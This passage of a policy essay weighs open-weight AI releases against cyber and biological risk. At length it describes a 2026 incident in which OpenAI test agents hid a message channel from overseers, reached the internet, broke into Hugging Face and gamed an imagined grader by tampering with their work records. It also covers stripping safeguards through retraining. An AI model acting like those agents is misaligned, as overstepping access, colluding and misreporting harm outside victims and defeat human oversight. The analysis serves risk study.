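Weak refusals also help some defenders. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, the previous model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the test (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). A hospital's security team that wants to break into its own network before a criminal does would run into the same refusals. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. Fasano and colleagues granted that the model's abilities can help defenders.

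Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes the two camps in the dispute as led by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both camps had money at stake, since Anthropic loses customers to free models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. But outside tests support the study's findings about what the model can do. CAISI, the US government's testing center, had already called GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable of hacking. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular also found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, which makes it less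 suitable for defense.

The better criticism is that the alarm over Mythos Preview was exaggerated. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued in early October that people had described Mythos Preview as a new class of weapon and that GLM-5.3 had since matched it. More than a month after anyone could download GLM-5.3, there was little public sign that much had changed. Lambert wrote that if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine".

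The PHP flaws followed, along with a run of other emergencies that people online named Black October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He thought "fine" understated an expensive and turbulent change in how the industry handles software. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one of several steps in an attack. A criminal with Epoch AI's Firefox page would still have to get people to visit it.

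Lambert is right that a working exploit in a laboratory isn't a disaster, and the people who predicted a disaster soon after release were wrong about the timing. His inference about April is weaker. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for four months when GLM-5.3 came out, and Anthropic says they had found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. A leak in April would have given them no such head start. How much the head start mattered depends on how many of those flaws they had repaired, and judging by the public ledger, they may not have repaired many.

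### A network with nobody defending it

The strongest closed models are well past this level. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 1, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. They succeeded without human help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and the models had to do original security research. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never broke in.

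The institute ran the test with the models' safeguards off and no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The result therefore provides a lot of evidence about attack but almost none about the balance between attack and defense. In the notation of premise 5, it shows that *A* can be very small when *D* is a fixed set of protections and nobody responds. A real company might notice the intruder, cut the connection or run its own model on the logs. But many companies would do none of these things, and for them an undefended network is a fair test. Since the best open-weight models trail by six to seven months on cyber, these companies may not have long to prepare.

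### Who would use the better tools

A month before GLM-5.3 came out, security researcher Joshua Saxe argued in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, which they can check before release.

His most interesting argument is that defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers. A skilled team can already break into almost any organization, as companies find when they hire one to test their security, so AI can raise its success rate only slightly. Defenders are losing, so they have a lot of room to improve and a strong reason to adopt new tools. He also pointed out that models good enough to write convincing scam messages had been available for several years without transforming crime.

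This argument holds for skilled attackers who make a fixed number of attacks. If a team breaks into 95 of the 100 companies it attacks each year, AI can add at most five more unless the team attacks more companies. But an AI that runs the attacks itself could let the team attack 10,000 companies, and it could let people with no skill carry out attacks too.

Murphy and Stone base their argument on that possibility. They divide companies into leading-edge organizations, such as Google, and trailing-edge ones, which run old software, understaff security and put off repairs. They cite a UK government survey, which found that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19 percent had given any staff security training in the past year.

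Murphy and Stone argue that this neglect has been fairly rational, because skilled hackers are scarce and most companies aren't worth their time. Suppose an attack takes $20,000 worth of skilled labor, works one time in ten and brings in $50,000 when it does. The expected return is only $5,000, so nobody attacks. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack makes an average profit of $4,000. The company is now worth attacking, even though it hasn't changed and has never been attacked before.

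Arrests have also deterred some attacks, and investigators often identify hackers by human habits, such as reusing the same code. An attack carried out mostly by a model would leave fewer such clues. Companies also don't pay for all the harm when their security fails. If hackers steal card numbers from a shop, much of the cost falls on its customers, so the shop has too little reason to prevent the theft.

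Saxe disagrees with Murphy and Stone less than their conclusions suggest. He wrote that what matters is who adopts the new abilities, how and how fast. The weaknesses he most wants defenders to fix with AI are exposed administrator pages, missing two-factor authentication and out-of-date software, which are typical of trailing-edge companies. He describes what defenders could do with AI, while Murphy and Stone describe what most have done so far. The rise in patching time from 32 days to 43 favors Murphy and Stone, although it may partly reflect the larger number of patches.

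If they are right, the results will differ sharply between organizations. Google could become harder to attack than ever while a regional hospital becomes much easier to attack, and an average of the two would show neither change. Cloud services narrow the difference somewhat, because a company that rents its software from Google gets Google's fixes without installing anything.

Saxe wanted the best hacking abilities to be widely available through closed models, with monitoring for abuse. He conceded that stronger American open-weight models would give attackers more ability without that monitoring, but he supported them anyway, mainly because he thought it more dangerous for Western companies to use Chinese models to run their servers.

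### Why biology may favor the attacker

Nvidia's open letter claimed that broad access helps defenders. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, Amodei replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely to him. In biology, he said, capable models might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American program that funded the development and early manufacture of Covid vaccines.

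That program was very fast by historical standards, and AI could not have sped up most of it. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design, the equivalent of writing a software patch, within days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Testing and manufacturing took up nearly all the time from then until December, when the United States first authorized a Covid vaccine. Giving people the doses took many more months.

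An outbreak can move faster than that. Suppose 100 people are infected and cases double every five days. If nothing slowed the spread, 26 doublings would bring the total to 6.7 billion in 130 days, or about four months. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or stay home, but the example shows why a vaccine that arrives after 11 months can't be the main defense against a fast-spreading disease.

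Software defenders have hope in the long run because a program has a limited number of flaws, and each repair removes one for good. Defenders against biological threats also lack this advantage. A vaccine against one virus usually does little against a different one, and nobody can redesign the human immune system and quickly update it in everyone.

Defenses that work even when the virus is unknown are the best answer to this. The air filters and masks Buterin proposes, for example, could slow the spread until a vaccine was ready. They don't require anyone to have an AI as good as the attacker's, so they give reason for hope about biology but little reason to publish models.

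Zuckerberg's reply to worries like Amodei's is that biological attacks have been rare and that physical materials are easier to control than knowledge. The second point is a good one, because a hacker needs only a laptop, while someone making a biological weapon must obtain a laboratory, equipment and biological material. Companies that make DNA to order can screen both orders and customers. This screening works whether people use open or closed models, but only if nearly every seller does it. Amodei, however, worries about weapons made from materials that are already easy to get.

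The rarity of past biological attacks is harder to interpret. They may be rare because few people want to commit them, in which case AI changes little, or because more people want to but lack the skill, in which case AI could make attacks more common. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five Americans, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an expert at an Army laboratory. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but they suggest that skill was an obstacle.

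### How much models help novices

Two studies from 2026 measured how much AI helps people without training, and their results differed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted tasks related to work with viruses, half with language models and half with only the internet. The core tasks were completed by 5.2 percent of those with AI (about four people) and 6.6 percent of the others (about five).

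The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a small hindrance as well as a large benefit. Because so few people finished, the trial could rule out a huge effect but not a moderate one.

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger benefit from language models in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which tested novices on tasks done entirely on a computer. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Nearly 90 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

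The studies support Zuckerberg's distinction between knowledge and physical work. AI supplied a lot of the knowledge, but people who had it still failed at the lab work about as often as people who didn't, and the lab work is what matters for a terrorist. But both studies used models from 2025. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so anyone can now download a model stronger than the ones the laboratory novices had.

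GLM-5.2 also refused none of the biology tasks in SaferAI's tests that could serve both medicine and weapons. Stricter refusals would obstruct some vaccine researchers too, because they ask many of the same questions. But even with a good answer, a vaccine researcher has to begin a clinical trial, while a programmer can use one to repair software the same day.

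## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when hundreds of its AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models for download. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion and work out what the agents had done. This is the closest real case so far of AI defending people against other AI that was acting without authorization.

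### What the agents were after

In OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to break in. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. From July 7 it launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to pass. They found a way to leave each other messages, and then a way to reach the internet.

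Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conducted for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, among other things. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

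Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating, and they hoped to find information about this grader at Hugging Face. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

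They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, by OpenAI's account, downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

### Who noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | A team at OpenAI saw some of this |
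| June 27 | Used a message board during an ExploitGym run | OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and let the run continue |
| July 5–7 | Had overloaded a shared software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Set up a new message board and got back online | |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | Hugging Face locked them out on July 13 |
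| July 13–19 | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| July 19–20 | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI had systems that monitored its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It later found that these systems would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how the company learned it was responsible. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its agents had collected, and Hugging Face had already canceled them.

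OpenAI controlled its closed models but did not use that control to stop the agents until almost a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

### What Hugging Face used AI for

Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had used Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 both to detect the attack and to understand its extent. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports only the second claim. The company's monitoring system raised the alert, using a language model that Hugging Face did not name to separate real warnings from the daily noise.

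After the break-in, the security team first tried to use leading closed models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and used it to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also meant that the analysis didn't send any of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

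The defense as a whole was slower. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, by the company's later count. They needed less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. The break-in began on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the first warnings went unanswered for a while.

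Hugging Face also didn't have to fight off all 700 agents at once. Early on July 12, a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. Something on OpenAI's end probably shut them down, though the investigators don't know what. The attack had largely died down by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest.

### The premises in practice

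The case is mildly encouraging for premise 1, that no system gets too far ahead. Hugging Face investigated its attackers with GLM-5.2, which was roughly seven months behind the leading models, judging by CAISI's assessment, and it was good enough for the investigation. But reading a log is easier than stopping an intruder who is still active, and nobody tested whether GLM-5.2 could do that.

The break-in is evidence against premise 2, that most AIs will behave well and won't share flaws. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon joined in. Nearly all of these agents were copies of one model, so their choices were closer to one bad decision than to 500 separate ones. OpenAI traced the behavior to training in which agents had sometimes earned rewards by cheating and by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch.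 Both habits became more common as training went on. Højmark and colleagues had measured the same tendency to please the grader in o3, but this time the victim was outside OpenAI.

However, the model's behavior depended on more than its weights. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that its customers get, attempts to break into other systems fell in some cases by a factor of more than 100. The same model can be a fairly good AI in one setting and a bad one in another, which makes it hard to count the good AIs.

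Premise 3 is that AIs will check each other. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI reports that a few took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. But no agent alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. Some of these thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 percent chance of alerting someone, the chance of all of them staying silent was about 6 in a million (0.99¹²⁰⁰). A clear way to report might have changed this, and it would take little effort to try.

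Many agents identified their own actions as wrong. One reasoned, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another stopped because it judged an action unauthorized, then continued when a different agent posted "GO".

This cooperation did not need the careful bargaining that Yudkowsky imagined between his staple-maker and his paperclip-maker. The agents mostly gave their discoveries away and rarely made explicit trades. Some ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Their cooperation is also a warning about Drexler's plan to prevent collusion by limiting communication, because OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart and they built their own channel out of a service for delivering software.

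The agents developed rules for their message board, which was devoted to cheating and hacking. They could claim a piece of work, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. After one agent was accidentally impersonated, some began signing their messages cryptographically. Hanson had hoped that AIs would keep the peace among themselves with laws that also protected people, but these rules mainly protected the agents' shared projects. In one exception, an agent asked whether it could email a researcher to request access to some data, and another vetoed this as manipulation.

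The records were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. They didn't catch the model lying, but they couldn't rule that out. The basic count of messages and attackers is more reliable than the finer points about motive.

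On premise 4, Hugging Face had the computing power and plenty of permission to act on its own systems, so it could cancel credentials and rebuild machines. The agents had also taken over a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and were using it as a base, and Hugging Face needed Modal to close it off. Hugging Face had no authority over the computers the agents were running on, and for a week it didn't know whose they were. Only OpenAI could shut the agents down. Time was the weakest part of the defense, as Byrnes and Kokotajlo would have expected.

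A smaller victim might also have lacked the hardware. One reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether companies with few AI chips were out of luck. Another replied that GLM-5.2 would run on four of Nvidia's small desktop machines.

Premise 5 concerns whether defense can win with comparable tools, and the attackers did better than the defenders that weekend. They found and used several previously unknown flaws in the systems of a company with a capable security team. Hugging Face had fixed the flaws they used to get in by the time it published its disclosure. That is far faster than most organizations install patches, but one case is far too little to estimate *k*.

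### An easy rogue to catch

The damage was limited partly because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to do harm. A gang with the same access might have demanded a ransom. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying that his company believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

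The agents weren't trying to survive either. They tampered with the records of their own work to fool the grader they imagined, but Wijk and colleagues found only weak and rare signs that they were trying to hide from people. When Hugging Face canceled their credentials, some of them reported it on the message board or decided to wait. A system that feared being shut down would have had reason to stay quiet and move somewhere OpenAI couldn't reach. These agents stayed on OpenAI's computers, so they were never fully rogue in the sense used here. OpenAI could still switch them off, and it did so once it noticed.

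The agents did collect a limited kind of power. Two-thirds of the 100 that joined at the busiest time were generally interested in getting credentials or control of shared systems. Some stopped thinking about their own tasks and looked for whatever access might be useful to the group. Getting a passing grade is as harmless a goal as fetching coffee in Russell's example, yet within days it led to administrator access at two companies. Nobody had deliberately built a drive for power into these agents, which LeCun thought would be necessary, but OpenAI's training had rewarded some of the habits behind their power-seeking.

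### Two readings of the same event

On July 27, eleven days after the disclosure and three days after an open letter in favor of open-weight models, Nvidia and other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. The alliance called for open research and called on regulators to support open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios's *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* describes plans to find, report and repair software flaws with open tools. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company and founding member, wrote that security now requires "a massively distributed community of defenders" who can inspect and adapt the systems they depend on. CrowdStrike also advised OpenAI on its investigation of the break-in.

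Hugging Face's experience is good evidence for part of this position. The company needed a model that would do the work and that it could run privately. An open-weight model met both needs, while the closed models it tried did not. The rogue agents came from a closed laboratory and were caught by an outside company with its own tools, so keeping weights secret had not kept the public safe from them.

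The Alliance also wants to make agents easier to monitor. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says that Nvidia is giving away software for testing, tracing and auditing agents. Such software is useful, but OpenAI already had effective monitors in July and hadn't turned them on for these tests.

People who worry about open weights draw the opposite lesson, because they expect that anyone will soon be able to download a model as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI also wrote that many outside models, "including open-source ones", would soon reach a comparable level. Counting from July, Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag in cyber capabilities would put such a model on the internet in January or February 2027.

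OpenAI ended the incident by stopping the tests, withdrawing the research model and locking up its weights. Nobody could do this with an open-weight model, and people who download one could also leave out the kind of instructions and software that made OpenAI's agents much less likely to attack.

The attack grew out of tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days with unusually large reasoning budgets. Few criminals could pay for that at today's prices, which is somewhat reassuring and supports Zuckerberg's point about computing power. But a smaller group of agents might still do a lot of harm to a company with weaker security than Hugging Face.

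These readings conflict less than they seem to. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it didn't refuse the company's requests and ran on its own machines. It didn't have to be as capable as the attackers' model. The case therefore supports giving defenders a competent model they control, but it offers little support for the claim that they need the weights of the most capable one.

### Whether vetted access would have been enough

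Closed models could have analyzed the log if their developers had lifted the safeguards for a defender they trusted. This worked in the METR investigation, where OpenAI's safeguards also hindered Wijk and colleagues until the company gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters on hacking. They called this version crucial to their work. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready before an attack, one that they can run themselves.

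A similar arrangement with a closed developer would also have to be in place beforehand, since an intruder who needs 13 hours could finish before an application was approved. As a well-known company, Hugging Face would probably have qualified, but it would still have had to send a log full of working credentials to another company's computers.

Hugging Face also didn't know whose model had attacked it. With vetted access only to OpenAI's models, it might have asked GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate a break-in that copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in. GLM-5.2 avoided that problem because a different company had trained it, but a closed model from another company would have done the same. So vetted access would probably have served Hugging Face about as well as GLM-5.2 did, as long as it had signed up in advance with more than one developer and was willing to share the log.

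## Whether the argument supports publishing model weights

Hugging Face needed a capable model it could run on its own machines, and GLM-5.2 was available because Z.ai had published it. That one case is not enough to support premise 6, the broader claim that freely downloadable weights help defenders more than attackers, compared with a world in which companies keep their weights private and sell access.

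In the notation of premise 5, publishing a model helps if it adds more than *k* times as much defense as attack. Suppose *k* is 2 and publication gives attackers the equivalent of $30 million in extra effort. Defenders then have to gain the equivalent of more than $60 million for the release to help.

### Four ways to distribute AI

What publication adds depends on what people would have without it.

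| Arrangement | Who can defend with AI | Who can attack with AI | Can anyone withdraw access? | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One closed developer | Customers it accepts, within its safeguards | Insiders, thieves and users who get past the safeguards | Yes, for everyone at once | One company, or the government that controls it |
| Several competing closed developers | Customers that any of them accepts | The same groups, at whichever company is the most careless | Yes, but each company only for its own models | A few companies and governments |
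| Closed models, with wider access for vetted defenders | The same customers, plus approved teams without the usual refusals | The same groups, plus anyone who fools the vetting | Yes | The same companies, which also choose the defenders |
| Open weights | Anyone with enough hardware and skill | Anyone with enough hardware and skill | No | More people, but mostly those with many computers |

The last three arrangements existed side by side in 2026, so the practical question is what open weights add to the other two.

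A hospital refused by the only AI developer has no alternative, but with several developers it can try another. One company's AI can also check another's, so having several developers already provides most of what premises 1 to 3 describe. Vetted access also removes the refusals for teams that qualify. Publishing the weights therefore mainly adds defenders nobody has vetted, such as a volunteer who maintains a small program, a clinic in a country that no leading company serves, or a security team that won't send its logs to anyone. It also gives the model to unvetted attackers. If the model is among the strongest, publication also brings more developers close to the leader, creating the kind of tight race that Bostrom feared.

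### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that hosts its own model can correct a mistake after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but couldn't have made anyone switch.

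The developer also can't monitor the copies, and as with GLM-5.3, anyone who has one can leave out the filters and train away the refusals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for people with no skill. Retraining a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safeguards by accident.

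Z.ai wrote that framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization. It recommends judging an open-weight model by the most dangerous version that a well-equipped team could make from it. An open model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that closed models have the same weakness whenever their developers let customers retrain them. Researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's retraining service for less than 20 cents. That is a good reason not to treat every closed model as safe, but a company that offers retraining can screen what customers submit, watch how they use the result and shut the service down.

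### Safeguards that survive retraining

The most promising way to make safeguards last is to remove dangerous material from the training text, so that the model never learns it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an experiment in which researchers filtered out text about biological hazards. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the subject later as models given safeguards only after training. According to Casper and colleagues, one such filter used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training, though it also removed many harmless documents.

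Filtering doesn't always work. A version applied to gpt-oss had little effect. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for simpler tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. A filtered model can still use a dangerous paper if the user supplies one.

Hacking may be the hardest case for filtering because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A filter that kept a gang's copy of a model from finding flaws in a hospital's network would also keep the hospital's copy from finding them first. A fully successful filter would therefore remove the ability that defenders need for the policing argument to work. Filtering is more promising in biology, because a hospital can do a great deal with AI that lacks knowledge of how to make viruses more dangerous.

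The other approach is to train the finished model so that its safeguards are hard to undo. Developers often report that these safeguards withstand retraining on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers tested them, the best lasted only several hundred steps of retraining. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to undo even a defense that held for thousands of steps.

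Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing before release how harmful it could become if someone deliberately retrained it. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI found that the retrained versions stayed below its threshold for high capability, but such tests are still hard to do reliably.

A developer can also release a model in stages and change the plan if problems turn up early. Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the weights last.

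### What closed models cannot offer

Private use and freedom from a provider's refusals both mattered in the Hugging Face investigation. Providers can lift refusals for researchers they have vetted, but this helps some researchers more than others. Defenders need to know how attacks work, yet Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Scientific American that some companies give special access to researchers who study defense, while academics who study attacks find it much harder to get (Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*).

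Outside inspection could reveal flaws that defending AIs share, and it also depends partly on open weights. Some methods for studying a model's internals require its weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) also notes that nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed model after the company retires it.

An open letter posted by Microsoft (2026) adds that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through paid APIs. An outage or a shared fault at those three could affect many companies at once. Open weights would let a business keep a backup model, though it would have to install any fixes itself.

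Some of these benefits don't require publication. A developer could let auditors examine the weights, or let a hospital run a private copy under contract. Every private copy adds a chance of theft, so developers would need a way to share a model without revealing its weights. One idea is to split the model between the user's machine and the developer's server, but researchers don't know how easily a user could reconstruct the part on the server. Another idea is to encrypt the model. According to Casper and colleagues, current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion.

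### Dangerous compared with what

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the danger of publishing a model is its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds to what people can already do with closed models, older software or a web search. They propose six steps for estimating it:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Find out how much of this harm occurs without open models.
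3. Find out what already protects people from it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to it.
5. Ask how easily new defenses could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Older software demanded some skill, whereas an adapted open model lets almost anyone make such images at home, and there is no good defense.

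The finding on software dates from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals were using open models to find flaws. Someone applying the test to GLM-5.3 would have to start again, and the result would depend on which model it was compared with. GLM-5.3 added little to what Mythos Preview could do, but compared with GLM-5.2, it added the ability to take over some test programs completely. GLM-5.2 is the right comparison for judging what the release gave to attackers, because criminals could get GLM-5.2 but not Mythos Preview.

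The baseline for marginal risk also rises with each release, because that model then counts as "already available" when the next developer decides. If 20 releases each add 5 percent to the existing risk, each increase looks minor, but together they multiply the risk by about 2.7 (1.05²⁰). OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it was no more dangerous than existing models, a standard that the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls "a moving target". DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the accumulated risk as well as the latest addition.

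Kapoor and colleagues don't present their test as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. The test doesn't weigh benefits against risks, and it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of.

### Using the delay before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals indefinitely is the wrong goal. She distinguishes the most advanced AI from AI that has reached some fixed level of ability. Training the most advanced model gets more expensive every year, so governments can keep track of the few projects that can afford it. But once a model reaches a given ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years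 later.

Terrorists need only a fixed level of capability, so a government trying to deny it to them would have to watch more and more people as the cost of reaching it fell. Toner compares this to a world in which bomb makers needed less and less uranium, until there was enough in the soil of a large garden. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that even real nuclear nonproliferation, which has a physical bottleneck, took decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military action.

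Toner's alternative is for governments and companies to strengthen their defenses during what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between learning that a dangerous ability is coming and the moment when anyone can have it. Better forecasts make the buffer start earlier, and a limited delay in publishing makes it end later. Some of the defenses would use the newest AI, but Toner's plan is much broader than "using good AI to defeat bad AI" and includes training the staff of power and water companies, screening DNA orders, and stockpiling masks.

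This gives qualified support to open weights. Toner values the existing lag between private models and their open equivalents, so her argument favors letting open models follow the leaders at a distance, but not publishing the leaders' models. Whether the lag is long enough depends on the task. In cyber capabilities it is six or seven months. A lag that long leaves time to install an ordinary software patch, but perhaps not to replace a hospital's old operating systems, and not to develop, test and produce a vaccine.

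Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more hopeful that there will be a warning. It argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, and that a government would crack down after the first few deaths. A crackdown couldn't recall the model used in those attacks, but it could prevent the release of a much more dangerous one. The essay concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that none may happen between those two stages.

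### Whom withholding delays

Toner's buffer helps only if defenders can prepare while attackers wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of the case where withholding delays some groups more than others. If a developer withholds a dangerous model, a state agency or a rich criminal group may steal it, copy it through distillation, or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital probably can't do any of these. Withholding would then delay the hospital more than the most capable attackers.

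The model has three groups: sophisticated adversaries, defenders, and opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get. Sophisticated adversaries and defenders each have a constant chance per unit of time of finding an adequate substitute. If that rate is λ a year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having nothing after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. The table shows their situation after one year. It treats opportunists as never finding a substitute by themselves.

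| Group | Average wait if the developer withholds | Chance of having a substitute after a year | What immediate release adds to that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | No end to it | 0% | 100 points |

The first two rows show Commey's main condition. Withholding a model gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. In that case, releasing a model that is equally useful to both helps defenders more. But this condition can't settle whether to release the model, because the third row shows that release helps opportunists most. The decision therefore depends heavily on how much harm opportunists would do.

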